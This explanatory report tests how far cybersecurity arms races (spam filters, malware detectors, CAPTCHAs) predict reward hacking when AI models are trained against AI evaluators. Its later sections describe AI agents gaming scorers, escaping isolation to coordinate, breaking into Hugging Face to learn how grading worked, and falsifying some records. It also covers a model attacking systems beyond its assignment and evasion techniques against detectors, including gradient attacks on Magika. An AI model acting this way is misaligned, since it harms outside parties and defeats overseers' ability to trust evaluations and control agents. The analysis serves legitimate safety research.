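# Limits of cybersecurity arms races as analogies for AI generator–detector contests

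## The two kinds of contest and the terms they need

In a generator–evaluator contest, one system produces outputs, another judges them, and the producing side gains when the judgement is favourable. Such contests have occurred in computer security since the 1990s, when spammers began writing messages to get past spam filters and virus authors began writing code to evade antivirus software. Developers of AI models now set up similar contests during training, in which a language model writes answers, a second model scores them, and training pushes the first towards higher scores. Writers on AI safety often use the security record to predict how such training will go. Whether those predictions are sound depends on how the two kinds of contest differ in detail.

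In this report, the generator is the system whose outputs are judged, such as a spammer's mailing program, a malware author's toolkit, or an AI model in training. The evaluator is any program or model that scores or classifies those outputs. A detector is an evaluator that answers one yes-or-no question, such as "is this spam?" or "is this a lie?". Ground truth is the correct label of an output, obtained independently of the evaluator being tested.

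### Spam filters, malware detectors and CAPTCHAs

A spam filter decides whether an email goes to the inbox or to a quarantine folder that the recipient rarely opens. Cormack (2006), in *Email Spam Filtering*, defines spam as unwanted communication that its sender means to deliver indiscriminately, despite any measures to stop it, so the definition already includes an opponent. Many filters score how spam-like a message looks and quarantine everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more spam but also quarantines more legitimate mail, which Cormack treats as generally the worse error. The spammer wins by delivering the payload, the part of an attack that must survive evasion for the attack to be worth making, such as a sales link. Sending is so cheap that, on Cormack's estimate, a campaign can be profitable if one target in ten thousand, or fewer, receives the message and responds.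 Spamming may therefore remain profitable even against a filter that stops 99 messages in 100.

A malware detector decides whether a program is safe to run. Its opponents write malware, which *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013) describes as code covertly inserted into another program to destroy data or otherwise compromise the victim's system. Antivirus vendors keep their designs secret, but *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) infers a typical pipeline of three layers. The first compares the file with signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware. The second uses a machine-learning model to inspect the code and metadata without running the program. The third runs the program in an isolated environment and classifies its behavior. Processing time rises from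 hundredths of a second to several seconds per file, so the later layers check only files that the earlier ones could not settle. The malware author wins when a variant gets past all three layers and still does its damage, and one compromised machine may be enough. The vendor can lose even if it stops every attack, because blocking harmless programs costs money and damages its reputation.

A CAPTCHA tests whether the visitor filling in a web form is a person. The website poses a puzzle to which it already has the answer, such as a distorted word, and admits whoever answers correctly. Its opponents write bots, programs that open thousands of email accounts or stuff online polls. The bot is the generator here because the website judges its answers, even though the website makes up the puzzles. *CAPTCHA* (2003), by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, requires that at least a fraction α of people pass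 with probability above β, and that any program that passes with probability above η be usable to solve an AI problem that researchers agree is hard. Setting several puzzles widens the gap between people's and bots' success rates. If a person solves nine puzzles in ten and a bot one in ten, a website that sets three fresh puzzles and requires at least two correct answers admits the person about 97% of the time and the bot about 3%.

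CAPTCHAs depend on people being better at the puzzles than programs are. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a benchmark covering 20 types of modern CAPTCHA, found that the best AI agents of the time performed far below human level, though a result from May 2025 is poor evidence about the gap today.

### How a model trains against an evaluator

Suppose a developer is training a model to summarise news reports and uses an AI judge, a language model that evaluates outputs, to mark each summary out of ten. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, here the summariser, is called the policy because it is treated as a rule for choosing outputs. Given a report, it assigns a probability to every possible summary.

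In one round the policy writes four summaries of the same report, and the judge gives them 4, 6, 7 and 9. The average is 6.5. The training algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that summaries like the 7 and the 9 become more probable and those like the 4 and the 6 less so, with a stronger push for scores further from the average. Then comes another report, and so on for many thousands of rounds. In symbols, with x for the report, y for the summary, r(x, y) for the judge's mark and θ for the parameters, a common form of the procedure looks for the θ that maximises

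J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_0)

Here E is the average over reports and over the summaries that the policy π_θ produces. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model, π_0, and β (unrelated to the β of the CAPTCHA definition) sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The formula includes the mark but not the developer's actual goal, a good summary.

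Suppose the judge scoring a policy's summaries of a report tends to add a point for exact figures but never checks them against the report. Early in training, summaries with figures score slightly higher, so the policy includes more figures. When the report has none, an invented figure gets the same point as a true one, so training also makes invented figures more likely. Scores then rise while the summaries get worse, which is an example of reward hacking, or scoring well with the evaluator without doing what the developer meant it to measure.

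Instead of a general-purpose judge, many developers use a reward model. They collect pairs of outputs, ask people which is better, and train a model to predict those preferences. The model's score then serves as the reward. FAR.AI (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, argues that this arrangement invites reward hacking, because the policy can meet the developer's objective by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes. FAR.AI rated the policy's incentive to exploit a reward model as high and its ability to do so as medium, but labeled both ratings subjective. The argument for the first rating is stronger than the data for either.

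Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure standing in for a goal becomes a worse guide to it once someone optimises the measure. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and the evaluator's error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. An output that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better than average and one point over-marked. Picking the top scorers therefore favours outputs with lucky errors as well as good ones. Training can be worse than picking, because it can move the policy towards outputs unlike any the evaluator was built on, where the errors may not stay small or random.

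In the adversarial form of the law, another party with its own aims works out what the measure rewards and shapes its outputs to suit. For example, *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine-learning systems, describes spammers who misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of ordinary mail. Word counts had been a fair guide to spam until spammers began writing with the counts in mind. A blind spot and an update rule were enough to produce the summariser's invented figures, without any such party.

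### Three AI settings

"AI against AI evaluators" covers at least three arrangements, and evidence about one can be nearly worthless for another.

Setting (a) is in-house training, in which a developer trains its own model against its own evaluator, as with the summariser. The developer owns both systems, sees every score, and can stop the run. It can also set aside a held-out evaluator, which it keeps out of training and uses only to test the finished model. FAR.AI points out that this separation is easily damaged, because a developer that abandons runs or changes training settings in response to the held-out evaluator's results puts some optimisation pressure on that evaluator.

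In outside evasion, setting (b), someone tunes a generator against a detector that belongs to somebody else. For example, a customer of a writing service might want essays that a rival company's AI-text detector will pass as human. How much the outsider knows about the detector now matters. White-box access means knowing the detector's parameters, which makes it possible to compute gradients through it and so find how small changes to an output would move the verdict. Query access means only being able to submit outputs and see the verdict or score. Even an outsider without white-box access is seldom wholly ignorant, since, as Biggio and Roli observe, anyone who knows a detector's task can guess a good deal about its training data and the features it uses. Real attackers may have less access than laboratory ones, however. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on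 ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this point about network intrusion detectors, programs that watch traffic for break-ins, whose owners neither publish the parameters nor invite outsiders to submit queries.

In joint training, setting (c), a single procedure updates the generator and evaluator together, each in response to the other's latest state. The familiar example is a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to make images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The distinction between joint and in-house training is not sharp, because a developer may refit a reward model on new human comparisons midway through a run. The more often the developer does this, the closer the process comes to joint training.

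Evasion by outsiders looks most like the security precedents, since the two sides are strangers with opposed interests. But the predictions that matter most for AI safety usually concern in-house training. A finding that outsiders can get essays past a commercial text detector therefore concerns the setting where the analogy was least in doubt.

### When an analogy supports a conclusion

To argue by analogy is to expect a new case to have the same outcome as a known case because the two share a feature. The shared feature supports that conclusion only if it helped produce the outcome in the known case, so counting resemblances is not enough to judge the argument. The test is whether the outcome in the known case would have changed without the feature.

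The claim that reward models will need constant repair because spam filters did gets little support from the fact that both learn from labelled examples. Signature-based antivirus software matches fixed byte patterns and learns nothing, yet Souppaya and Scarfone report that it cannot keep up with attackers who use toolkits to send each victim a different variant. Learning from examples was evidently not necessary for the problem to arise. A better basis for the comparison is that attackers could vary their outputs with little effort, without spoiling the payload, faster than defenders revised the detector. If a training run has that feature, the claim gains real support.

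Differences need the same treatment. For example, spammers are people who want money, and a summariser in training is not. This weakens the analogy only if the spammers' motive has effects that selection by score cannot produce.

Claims about cause and effect in security history are matters of judgement, because that history is not a controlled experiment. The differences among the three precedents help with those judgements. For instance, CAPTCHA designers publish their code while antivirus vendors hide theirs, so an outcome common to both is unlikely to depend on secrecy.

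Seven conditions may have shaped the outcomes in security. The table states each condition as a claim and shows whether it holds for each security precedent and AI setting. The security columns describe the classic contests, in which people wrote the spam and malware. The AI columns are inferred from how each setting usually works, not from measurements, and "varies" marks conditions that depend on the parties' choices.

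| Condition | Spam | Malware | CAPTCHA | (a) In-house training | (b) Outside evasion | (c) Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access: the generator's side can learn how the evaluator judges its outputs | Partly, from what gets delivered | Partly; the design is secret, but verdicts are visible | Yes; the code is public | Yes; every output gets a score | Varies with who may query the detector | Yes; scores, often gradients too |
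| Speed: the generator changes faster than the evaluator | Varies; both sides revise often | Yes; toolkits give each victim a new variant | No; a better solver takes new research | Yes, while the evaluator stays fixed | Usually | No; both keep changing |
| Outside labels: ground truth reaches the evaluator's owner from outside the contest | Yes; recipients report mistakes | Yes, but slowly; analysts study samples | Yes for the puzzle's answer, no for who solved it | Varies; only where someone checks the outputs | Only for texts of known origin | Yes for real or generated, no for quality |
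| Shared data: generator and evaluator learned from the same material | Rarely | Rarely | No; the test does not learn | Often, if both are language models | Often in part | Yes, at least in part |
| Capability: the two sides are about equally capable | Roughly; people work on both | Roughly; people work on both | No; the test needs solvers worse than people | Varies with the choice of evaluator | Varies | Usually; developers try to keep a balance |
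| Cost: passing costs the attacker something of value | Yes; the payload must stay readable | Yes; the code must still work | Partly; no payload, but solving takes effort | Little, beyond penalties the developer adds | Yes; the text must still serve its purpose | Little, beyond penalties the developer adds |
| Control: one party controls both sides | No | No | No | Yes | No | Usually |

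## The argument from spam, malware and CAPTCHAs, and the objection that training has no attacker

People who use security history to predict how AI training will go rarely write out every step of the argument. In full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A fixed detector gets worse once its opponents adapt to it.
2. Defenders who keep updating the detector can keep up with the opponents.
3. The result is a lasting contest in which some bad outputs get through, but few enough to tolerate.
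4. AI generators and AI evaluators resemble spammers and spam filters in the respects that produced this result.
5. So training AI models against AI evaluators will also lead to a lasting contest at a tolerable loss.

Steps 1 to 3 describe what happened in security. Most of the disagreement is about step 4, which brings in AI, but the first three steps also need some qualification.

### The historical steps

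Microsoft trained its first spam filters on email that 20 users had sorted by hand, then left the filters unchanged for many months. Words such as "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam for a long time. Problems began when filters became common enough for spammers to start wording their emails to evade them. Step 1 therefore needs its condition that the opponents adapt, because a fixed filter can keep working quite well if nobody is trying to beat it.

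Figures from Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, show how spammers adapted. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised its text by replacing letters with character codes, which the recipient's screen displayed as normal text. Legitimate senders hardly ever do this, so the disguise was itself a sign of spam. Spammers gave it up shortly after Microsoft and other providers began checking for it, and by 2004 its share was 0%. Another disguise used hidden formatting to break up telltale words. Spammers could do this in many ways, some hard to detect, and its share of Hotmail's spam rose from 7% in 2003 to 15% in 2004.

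These figures support steps 1 and 2 together. Defenders eliminated a particular disguise within about a year, and spam as a whole shifted towards whatever still worked. However, the percentages are shares of spam sent, so they show which tricks spammers favoured but not how much spam reached anyone.

The evidence for step 3 is that spam grew from about 10% of email in 1998 to as much as 80% within a decade, but only a small fraction of it reached users. For most of them, it became an annoyance rather than a reason to give up email. This was partly due to defenses that ignore the text of a message, such as blocking internet addresses known to send spam. An AI judge marking a summary has only the summary and the original report, so these defenses have no obvious equivalent in training.

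Step 3 also doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2 alone, because whether a loss is tolerable depends on how much harm each miss does. A missed spam message wastes a few seconds of someone's time, while one missed piece of malware may compromise a whole company's network. In training, the harm from a wrongly rewarded output depends heavily on how soon someone notices it.

CAPTCHAs fit step 2 worst of all, because nothing guarantees that a website can replace a broken puzzle with another that still defeats programs.

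### Reactive and proactive defense

Biggio and Roli describe the usual security contest as a reactive cycle, in which each side learns from what the other has already done. An attacker studies the defense and devises an attack that gets past it. The designer then studies the attack and devises a countermeasure.

Their example is image spam. Filters in 2005 mostly examined text, so spammers began putting their messages in attached pictures, and they sent a great deal of image spam in 2006 and 2007. Some defenders compared attachments with signatures of known spam images, and others used software to read the text in pictures. Spammers then added random visual noise to the images. The noise resembled the distortions in CAPTCHAs, so spammers were exploiting the same weakness in machine vision that websites relied on to keep bots out. Defenders next trained classifiers on simple visual features.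 Image spam declined, and spammers moved on to other tricks.

Each of these countermeasures came after the attack it was meant to stop, and a defender who only reacts has no protection against a new attack. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend a proactive cycle. Before releasing a system, the designer identifies plausible threats, simulates the attacks, adds countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeats the process. To do this systematically, the designer specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the system, and how the attacker can change the input.

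Both cycles have counterparts in AI training. A developer who notices that a summariser is inventing figures, corrects the judge and resumes training is working reactively. A proactive developer would look for summaries that the judge scores too highly before training starts, perhaps by having another model write them. But this only covers the threats the developer thinks of. A designer in 2004 who had simulated every possible rewording of a spam message would still have missed image spam, which put the message in a picture instead of text.

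### Opposite forecasts from the same history

Inboxes stayed usable while spam grew to most of the world's email, so an optimist can predict that developers who keep repairing their evaluators will limit reward hacking to a similar nuisance. A pessimist can cite the disguise that doubled its share in a year and predict that no evaluator will stay reliable for long.

*AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, a February 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, is pessimistic about detecting AI-written text. Magazines, courts, academic journals and employers are receiving large volumes of it, and many now use AI to sort through what arrives. Schneier and Sanders call these contests arms races. They think it unlikely that any editor or technology can keep telling human writing from machine writing, and they expect that defensive AI "will never achieve supremacy".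 They argue from these recent cases rather than from spam, though the spam record would support their argument equally well. They still recommend that institutions use AI to cope with the volume and limit fraud, which is roughly how email providers use spam filters.

The optimist and the pessimist may both be right, since the optimist means how much gets through while defenders keep working, and the pessimist means whether defenders can ever stop. Spam filtering works well enough for most people, even though the work of maintaining it never ends. Anyone who applies this history to AI has to say which question matters in their case. A steady error rate may be acceptable for a magazine that screens submissions, but it may not be for a developer who needs to know, before releasing a model, that training hasn't taught it some serious misbehavior.

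### The objection that training isn't an opponent

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, rejects step 4. He considers computer security a poor guide to training AI systems with good values, because a security engineer faces an intelligent adversary who looks for any flaw in the defense and exploits it, and training usually involves no such adversary. The mathematical rules by which training changes a model don't "think back", the phrase both sides of this debate use for noticing the developer's precautions and planning ways around them.

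Pope accepts that the habits of security engineers would be appropriate if a developer had already created a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with the developer's, because that AI would be thinking about how to counter the developer. But he thinks the real research question is how to build an AI that doesn't game its specifications in the first place. He thinks researchers have made enormous progress on this, mostly by starting from large pretrained models, which already tend to generalise well from limited instructions. His example is RoBERTa, a language model that relied on superficial shortcuts in a small training set when it had little pretraining, but favoured the proper linguistic rule when it had more.

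The example is weaker evidence about reward hacking than it looks. In experiments of that kind, the shortcut and the rule fit the training examples about equally well, so a mild preference for the rule is enough for the model to learn it. In reward hacking, the shortcut scores higher, so a good tendency from pretraining has to persist while training keeps pushing the model toward the shortcut.

### Blind selection

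A process can find an evaluator's flaws without an adversary. In the simplest case, which involves no learning, a program generates 1,000 summaries of a report and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Suppose that one summary in a thousand happens to contain something that the judge wrongly gives full marks, and that no sound summary scores as high. If the program generated only one summary, the chance of ending up with a flawed one would be 0.1%. With 1,000 to choose from, the chance is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, even though nobody was looking for the flaw.

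Reinforcement learning can produce a much larger effect. For the training objective J(θ) in the previous section, the ideal end-point has a known form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training multiplies the starting probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If flawed summaries score Δ points higher than sound ones, training multiplies the odds of a flawed summary by exp(Δ/β). With a starting rate of one flawed summary in a thousand, a one-point advantage and β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, and flawed summaries end up as roughly 96% of the output. With a heavier penalty on movement, β = 0.5, the multiplier is only about 7 and the flawed share stays below 1%.

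The formula also supports Pope's point about pretraining. Pretraining largely determines the starting probabilities, and if the flawed output began at one in a billion, even with β = 0.1 it would end at about one in 45,000. In practice, the model would probably never produce it during training. The absence of an attacker therefore matters less than how often the starting model produces the flawed output, how many points the flaw earns, and how hard the developer optimises.

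Blind selection is still more limited than a spammer. It can only favour outputs that the generator already produces occasionally or can reach by small steps, each scoring a little better than the last. Somebody had to think of image spam, because trial and error with the wording of a text message wouldn't have turned it into a picture.

### An adversary as an estimate of the worst case

Even if training has no adversary, a developer may learn something by bringing one in. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini argues that if someone maliciously trying to make a system fail can't do it, randomness won't either, because the adversary would already have found anything that chance could find. A deliberate attack is therefore a way to estimate the worst case, even for developers whose worry is that a model will discover by chance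 how to deceive its users.

Surviving a determined attack is good evidence that an evaluator will survive accidents, but an evaluator that fails under attack may still do well in a training run that never encounters the flaw. The distinction matters because the record Carlini describes is so discouraging. Attackers can make an image classifier label a cat as guacamole through changes people can barely see. By his count, researchers wrote over nine thousand papers on such attacks in ten years and made very limited progress. He broke a defense from a leading security conference with a one-character change, after which the classifier's accuracy was 5% under attack, compared with 92% on ordinary images. But the attacker in this research knows the whole model and may alter any pixel, and Carlini himself says researchers may have set themselves too hard a problem. If training puts less pressure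 on the evaluator than such an attacker does, a forecast for AI training based on this record would be too pessimistic.

The reassuring half of Carlini's argument holds only if the adversary searches at least as well as the training run will. A few testers who try a hundred outputs each can't rule out a flaw that an algorithm will find by trying a million. Carlini also says that he can check a defense for image classifiers in two days, but doubts that anyone knows how to do the same for a language model. So the worst-case estimate is hardest to get for language models, where AI developers would most like to have it.

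### Ordinary reward hacking

Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing code that works and deducts marks for each security hole that an AI reviewer finds. Suppose also that leaving out some safety checks makes code simpler and more likely to pass its tests. Training will then discourage the omissions that the reviewer catches and encourage the ones that it misses. After enough rounds, the holes left in the model's code are mostly ones the reviewer can't detect, which is what a malware author would want, even though nothing in the process aimed at that result.

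Hotmail's figures show the same pattern. Spammers stopped using the disguise that filters caught and made more use of the one that filters often missed. Greed explains why they sent spam at all, but the pattern required only that they drop what failed and repeat what worked, and a training algorithm does the same with outputs. Judging by this part of the security record, Pope's observation that training has no attacker is correct but doesn't affect the prediction.

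*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic saw this sort of reward hacking in their reinforcement-learning runs, and predicts that larger-scale training will make it worse. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) calls it a common problem in both training and evaluations.

Rewarding exploits in training may also change the model that the developer ends up with. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article, describes a test in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for taking shortcuts on tasks with known loopholes. Afterwards the model was more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in a cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. This account is second-hand and gives no numbers, so it is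 weak evidence. If the finding is right, rewarding accidental exploits can make deliberate ones more likely.

In a related reply, Pope's critics accept that the training process is neutral but argue that it is a search for a program that scores well, and that the program it finds may be intelligent. A safeguard that works because the model isn't reasoning about it may fail once the model starts to. Since Pope agrees that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, the remaining dispute is over how often ordinary choices of scoring rule and training data produce one. His critics think most choices do, and that avoiding this takes a security engineer's caution from the start. Pope thinks pretraining has made good outcomes much easier to reach.

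### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence on whether a trained model can reason about its evaluator as a spammer reasons about a filter. OpenAI was testing agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake.

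In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on an investigation they carried out for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

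The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Within hours, they had a general way to obtain the hidden strings without solving the tasks. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how each agent had got its answer and disqualify the cheats. OpenAI had not implemented any such check, but agents spent days on ways around it and broke into Hugging Face partly in the hope of finding clues. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, says that learning about the scorer was the most common reason for joining the attack, ahead of finding solutions to particular tasks.

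Blind selection by score can't explain these events as they unfolded, because the agents were predicting what an unseen evaluator would do before it had marked them. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified records, although all the falsifications they noticed were small tests. The agents' behavior is closer to the invention of image spam than to the gradual rise of a disguise that happens to work. It also falls within Pope's exception, because the agents were, in the relevant sense, thinking back.

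The agents were not necessarily hostile to OpenAI. Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and the company's technical report describes them as a byproduct of trying to solve the evaluations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* likewise interprets the episode as an AI pursuing success at its task in ways that its creators didn't intend. The lack of hostility makes little difference to the security analogy, because spammers aren't hostile to filters either. They study filters because filters block the messages they want to deliver.

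The scoring may have encouraged the agents to cheat. According to Financiarul, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two coauthors found that an agent received the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. An agent with an impossible task therefore had nothing to lose by trying to cheat.

The investigators' account of the agents' motives warrants caution. They inferred motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, and had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to read the transcripts. The investigators noticed no cases of it lying in its analysis, but weren't confident that they would have detected any. The counts of agents and messages are less vulnerable to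 this problem than the account of motives.

More importantly for the dispute with Pope, the incident happened during an evaluation, not a training run. It is good evidence that current training methods can produce a model that studies its evaluator as an obstacle, but much weaker evidence about how often they do so or which part of training was responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists among METR's open questions whether investigators can trace such misbehavior to particular reinforcement-learning runs that reinforced it. OpenAI has said that its agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May 2026, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine those events, which were outside the scope of their agreement with the company.

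## What the generator can learn about its evaluator

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how a scorer worked before it had scored any of their answers. Most generators have more information because they can observe reactions to their output. A spammer may notice that some messages get replies and others don't, and a model in training receives a score for every answer. How quickly a generator finds its evaluator's weaknesses depends largely on how much it can learn from these reactions.

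### Four levels of access

Feedback from an evaluator comes at four levels:

- With no feedback, the generator's side sends out its work and never learns how the evaluator treated it.
- A pass-or-fail verdict shows which side of the evaluator's threshold an output fell on.
- A numerical score also shows by how much, so the generator's side can compare one failure with another.
- Gradients show how the score would move if any part of the output changed slightly.

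The judge that adds a point for exact figures without checking them might pass summaries that score at least 7 out of 10. A writer with no feedback has to guess that figures matter. A writer who gets only pass-or-fail verdicts sees the effect only when the extra point lifts a summary from 6 to 7, because a rise from 4 to 5 is still a fail. A writer who gets scores can find the extra point by comparing two summaries that differ only in one figure. Gradients would show where a change raises the score most, without any trial and error.

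Query access, as defined earlier, covers verdicts and scores. White-box access adds gradients, if the evaluator has them. Knowing how an evaluator works is different from getting feedback on particular outputs, and the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025) accordingly lists an attacker's knowledge and capabilities under separate headings. For example, a CAPTCHA's code is public, but a bot that submits an answer still gets only a verdict.

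| Contest | Usual level | What the generator's side gets |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | None, or verdicts | Nothing, unless something reports back that a message arrived |
| Malware | Verdicts | Results from antivirus products that authors can try out before an attack |
| CAPTCHA | Verdicts | Admission or refusal; the public code also supplies practice puzzles with answers |
| (a) In-house training | Scores | A mark for every output |
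| (b) Outside evasion | Verdicts or scores | Whatever the detector's owner displays; gradients if the owner has published the model |
| (c) Joint training | Scores or gradients | Gradients in image-generating networks, usually scores for text |

The malware row needs explanation because antivirus vendors don't invite criminals to submit queries. Carlini (2021), in slides on attacks that matter in practice, lists malware detection as a problem where the attacker has almost no query access and knows neither the model nor the features it uses. Criminals have partly got round this by paying for verdicts. INCIBE's *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated* reports that police seized AVCheck, a service that let malware authors check whether antivirus programs would detect their files. Dutch police described it as one of the world's most widely used services of its kind.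 Malware authors therefore depended on a specialist supplier that could be shut down.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. The respondents' companies similarly tended either to let outsiders query a model and see its outputs or to give them no access. The survey also found that academic studies of evasion tend to assume more queries than real attackers could make.

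### Spam with and without feedback

The clearest comparison of attacks with and without feedback comes from John Graham-Cumming of POPFile, a spam filter that learns from each user's own mail which words are typical of spam. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks on POPFile that he presented in 2004. Both added random words to a short spam message. Without feedback, only 0.04% of the padded messages got past the filter. In the other attack, each message reported back if it arrived, and after sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had found a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter.

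He still considered the successful attack impractical. The words worked against one person's filter, and repeating the attack for a million recipients would take ten billion messages. An email program could also stop it by refusing to load the remote images that reported back to the attacker.

Attackers sometimes succeed without feedback. Graham-Cumming's review of other people's tests includes one in which adding a hundred random words got spam past the filter SpamBayes, but not past its rival CRM-114. Critics objected that the test messages had almost none of the header information that such filters rely on. In another test, random words failed but words typical of legitimate mail succeeded. A good guess about what the filter has learned can therefore partly substitute for feedback. Paul Graham, who popularised this type of filter, argued in 2002 that such guesses would be hard, because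 the words that best indicate legitimate mail are the names of a user's friends and the jargon of their job, which differ from person to person.

Graham-Cumming also tried a new attack that used no feedback and flooded a filter with meaningless messages to distort what it learned. He needed 341,700 of them to get 101 spam messages delivered, or about 3,400 for each success. He advised defenders to retrain filters regularly and make sure spammers receive no feedback.

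### Trainable models and compiled programs

Spammers and malware authors had no gradients to use against the classic defenses. A signature either matches a file or doesn't, so the result doesn't show which small changes would bring the file closer to evading detection. Evaluators built from neural networks do have gradients, because training uses them, and an attacker can use them too. As Carlini puts it in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model."

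Training a network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its error. Write f_φ for an evaluator with parameters φ, x for an input, y for the correct label, L for the loss (a number that grows as the evaluator's answer gets worse) and η for a small step size. A training step is

φ ← φ − η ∇_φ L(f_φ(x), y)

An attack uses the same loss but holds the parameters still and changes the input, in the direction that makes the answer worse:

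x ← x + η ∇_x L(f_φ(x), y)

Differentiating the loss makes both steps possible. Carlini found this surprising, because nothing similar works on a compiled C++ program. Such a program has no loss to differentiate, so people have to look for its bugs one at a time. Security researchers have tools that run software on large numbers of test inputs, but these search by trial and error and don't follow a gradient.

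The argument has two limits that matter for AI judges. First, the attacker needs the evaluator's parameters, or those of a model similar enough for the same errors to carry over. Second, the calculation works most directly on images, because pixels can change by tiny amounts. Text consists of separate words, and no word lies halfway between "profit" and "loss". Carlini says that attacks on language models therefore need a different kind of search. He allows that text may be easier to defend, because a passage offers far fewer possible changes than an image.

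### Real attackers and gradients

An attack can be possible without being common. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none in which an attacker had used gradients. They then examined web pages from a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing sites that imitate banks and other trusted organisations. In July 2022 the detector had given uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

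This is decent evidence about what attackers usually do, but it can't rule out exceptions. Incident databases contain only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. The phishing sample has a more specific gap, because it consists of pages the detector was uncertain about. It would leave out any phishing page that the detector confidently classified as legitimate. The researchers say that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title.

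Their explanation for the pattern is that an attacker picks whichever working method takes the fewest resources. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team had submitted first and the winners last, so the order might have been different if the contest had counted time as well as queries.

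Gmail's malware detection includes Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type so that the right specialised scanner can examine it. Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same parameters as the public version, so attackers could easily compute its gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers with this access could make Magika misidentify a file in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes, while the file still worked.

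They then tested how much keeping the parameters private would help. Using a single substitute model they had trained on similar data, they fooled the target only 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes. But attackers who trained more substitutes recovered most of the lost success rate. Giving the private model a different architecture or having it read different parts of the file also helped only against attackers with little computing power. Training the model on examples of the attack reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90% in the strongest version.

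The defense that worked added a secret key. It uses the key to scramble each file's bytes with a single round of AES, a standard encryption method, before the private model reads them, and the model learns to classify the scrambled files. An attacker with 512 substitute models, each built around a different key, succeeded only 20% of the time even when changing 50 bytes. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google put the defense into Gmail.

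These rates measure how often Magika got the file type wrong, and fooling it is only one step in delivering malware. The researchers did get a malicious PDF past all of Gmail's detection, including checks other than Magika, but only as a single proof of concept. They point out that the number of bytes changed is a poor measure of effort, since a malware author can often change a thousand bytes as easily as ten. Even so, the study qualifies the economic explanation. Publishing the model had made gradients easy to compute, so an attacker who picks the easiest method might have used them.

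### What the policy receives in reinforcement learning

In most reinforcement learning, the policy receives only the evaluator's score. It therefore can't use gradients to find the evaluator's errors, as Carlini's attacker does, even when the evaluator is a trainable AI judge or reward model. People who compare training to an adversarial attack often assume that the policy has access to those gradients.

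The mathematics makes this plain. Leave aside the KL penalty and consider one report x. The policy's expected mark is the sum, over all possible summaries y, of the probability π_θ(y | x) multiplied by the mark r(x, y). Changing the policy's parameters θ changes the probabilities, but the mark for any given summary stays the same. Differentiating the sum, and using the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, gives the policy-gradient formula:

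∇_θ E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)]

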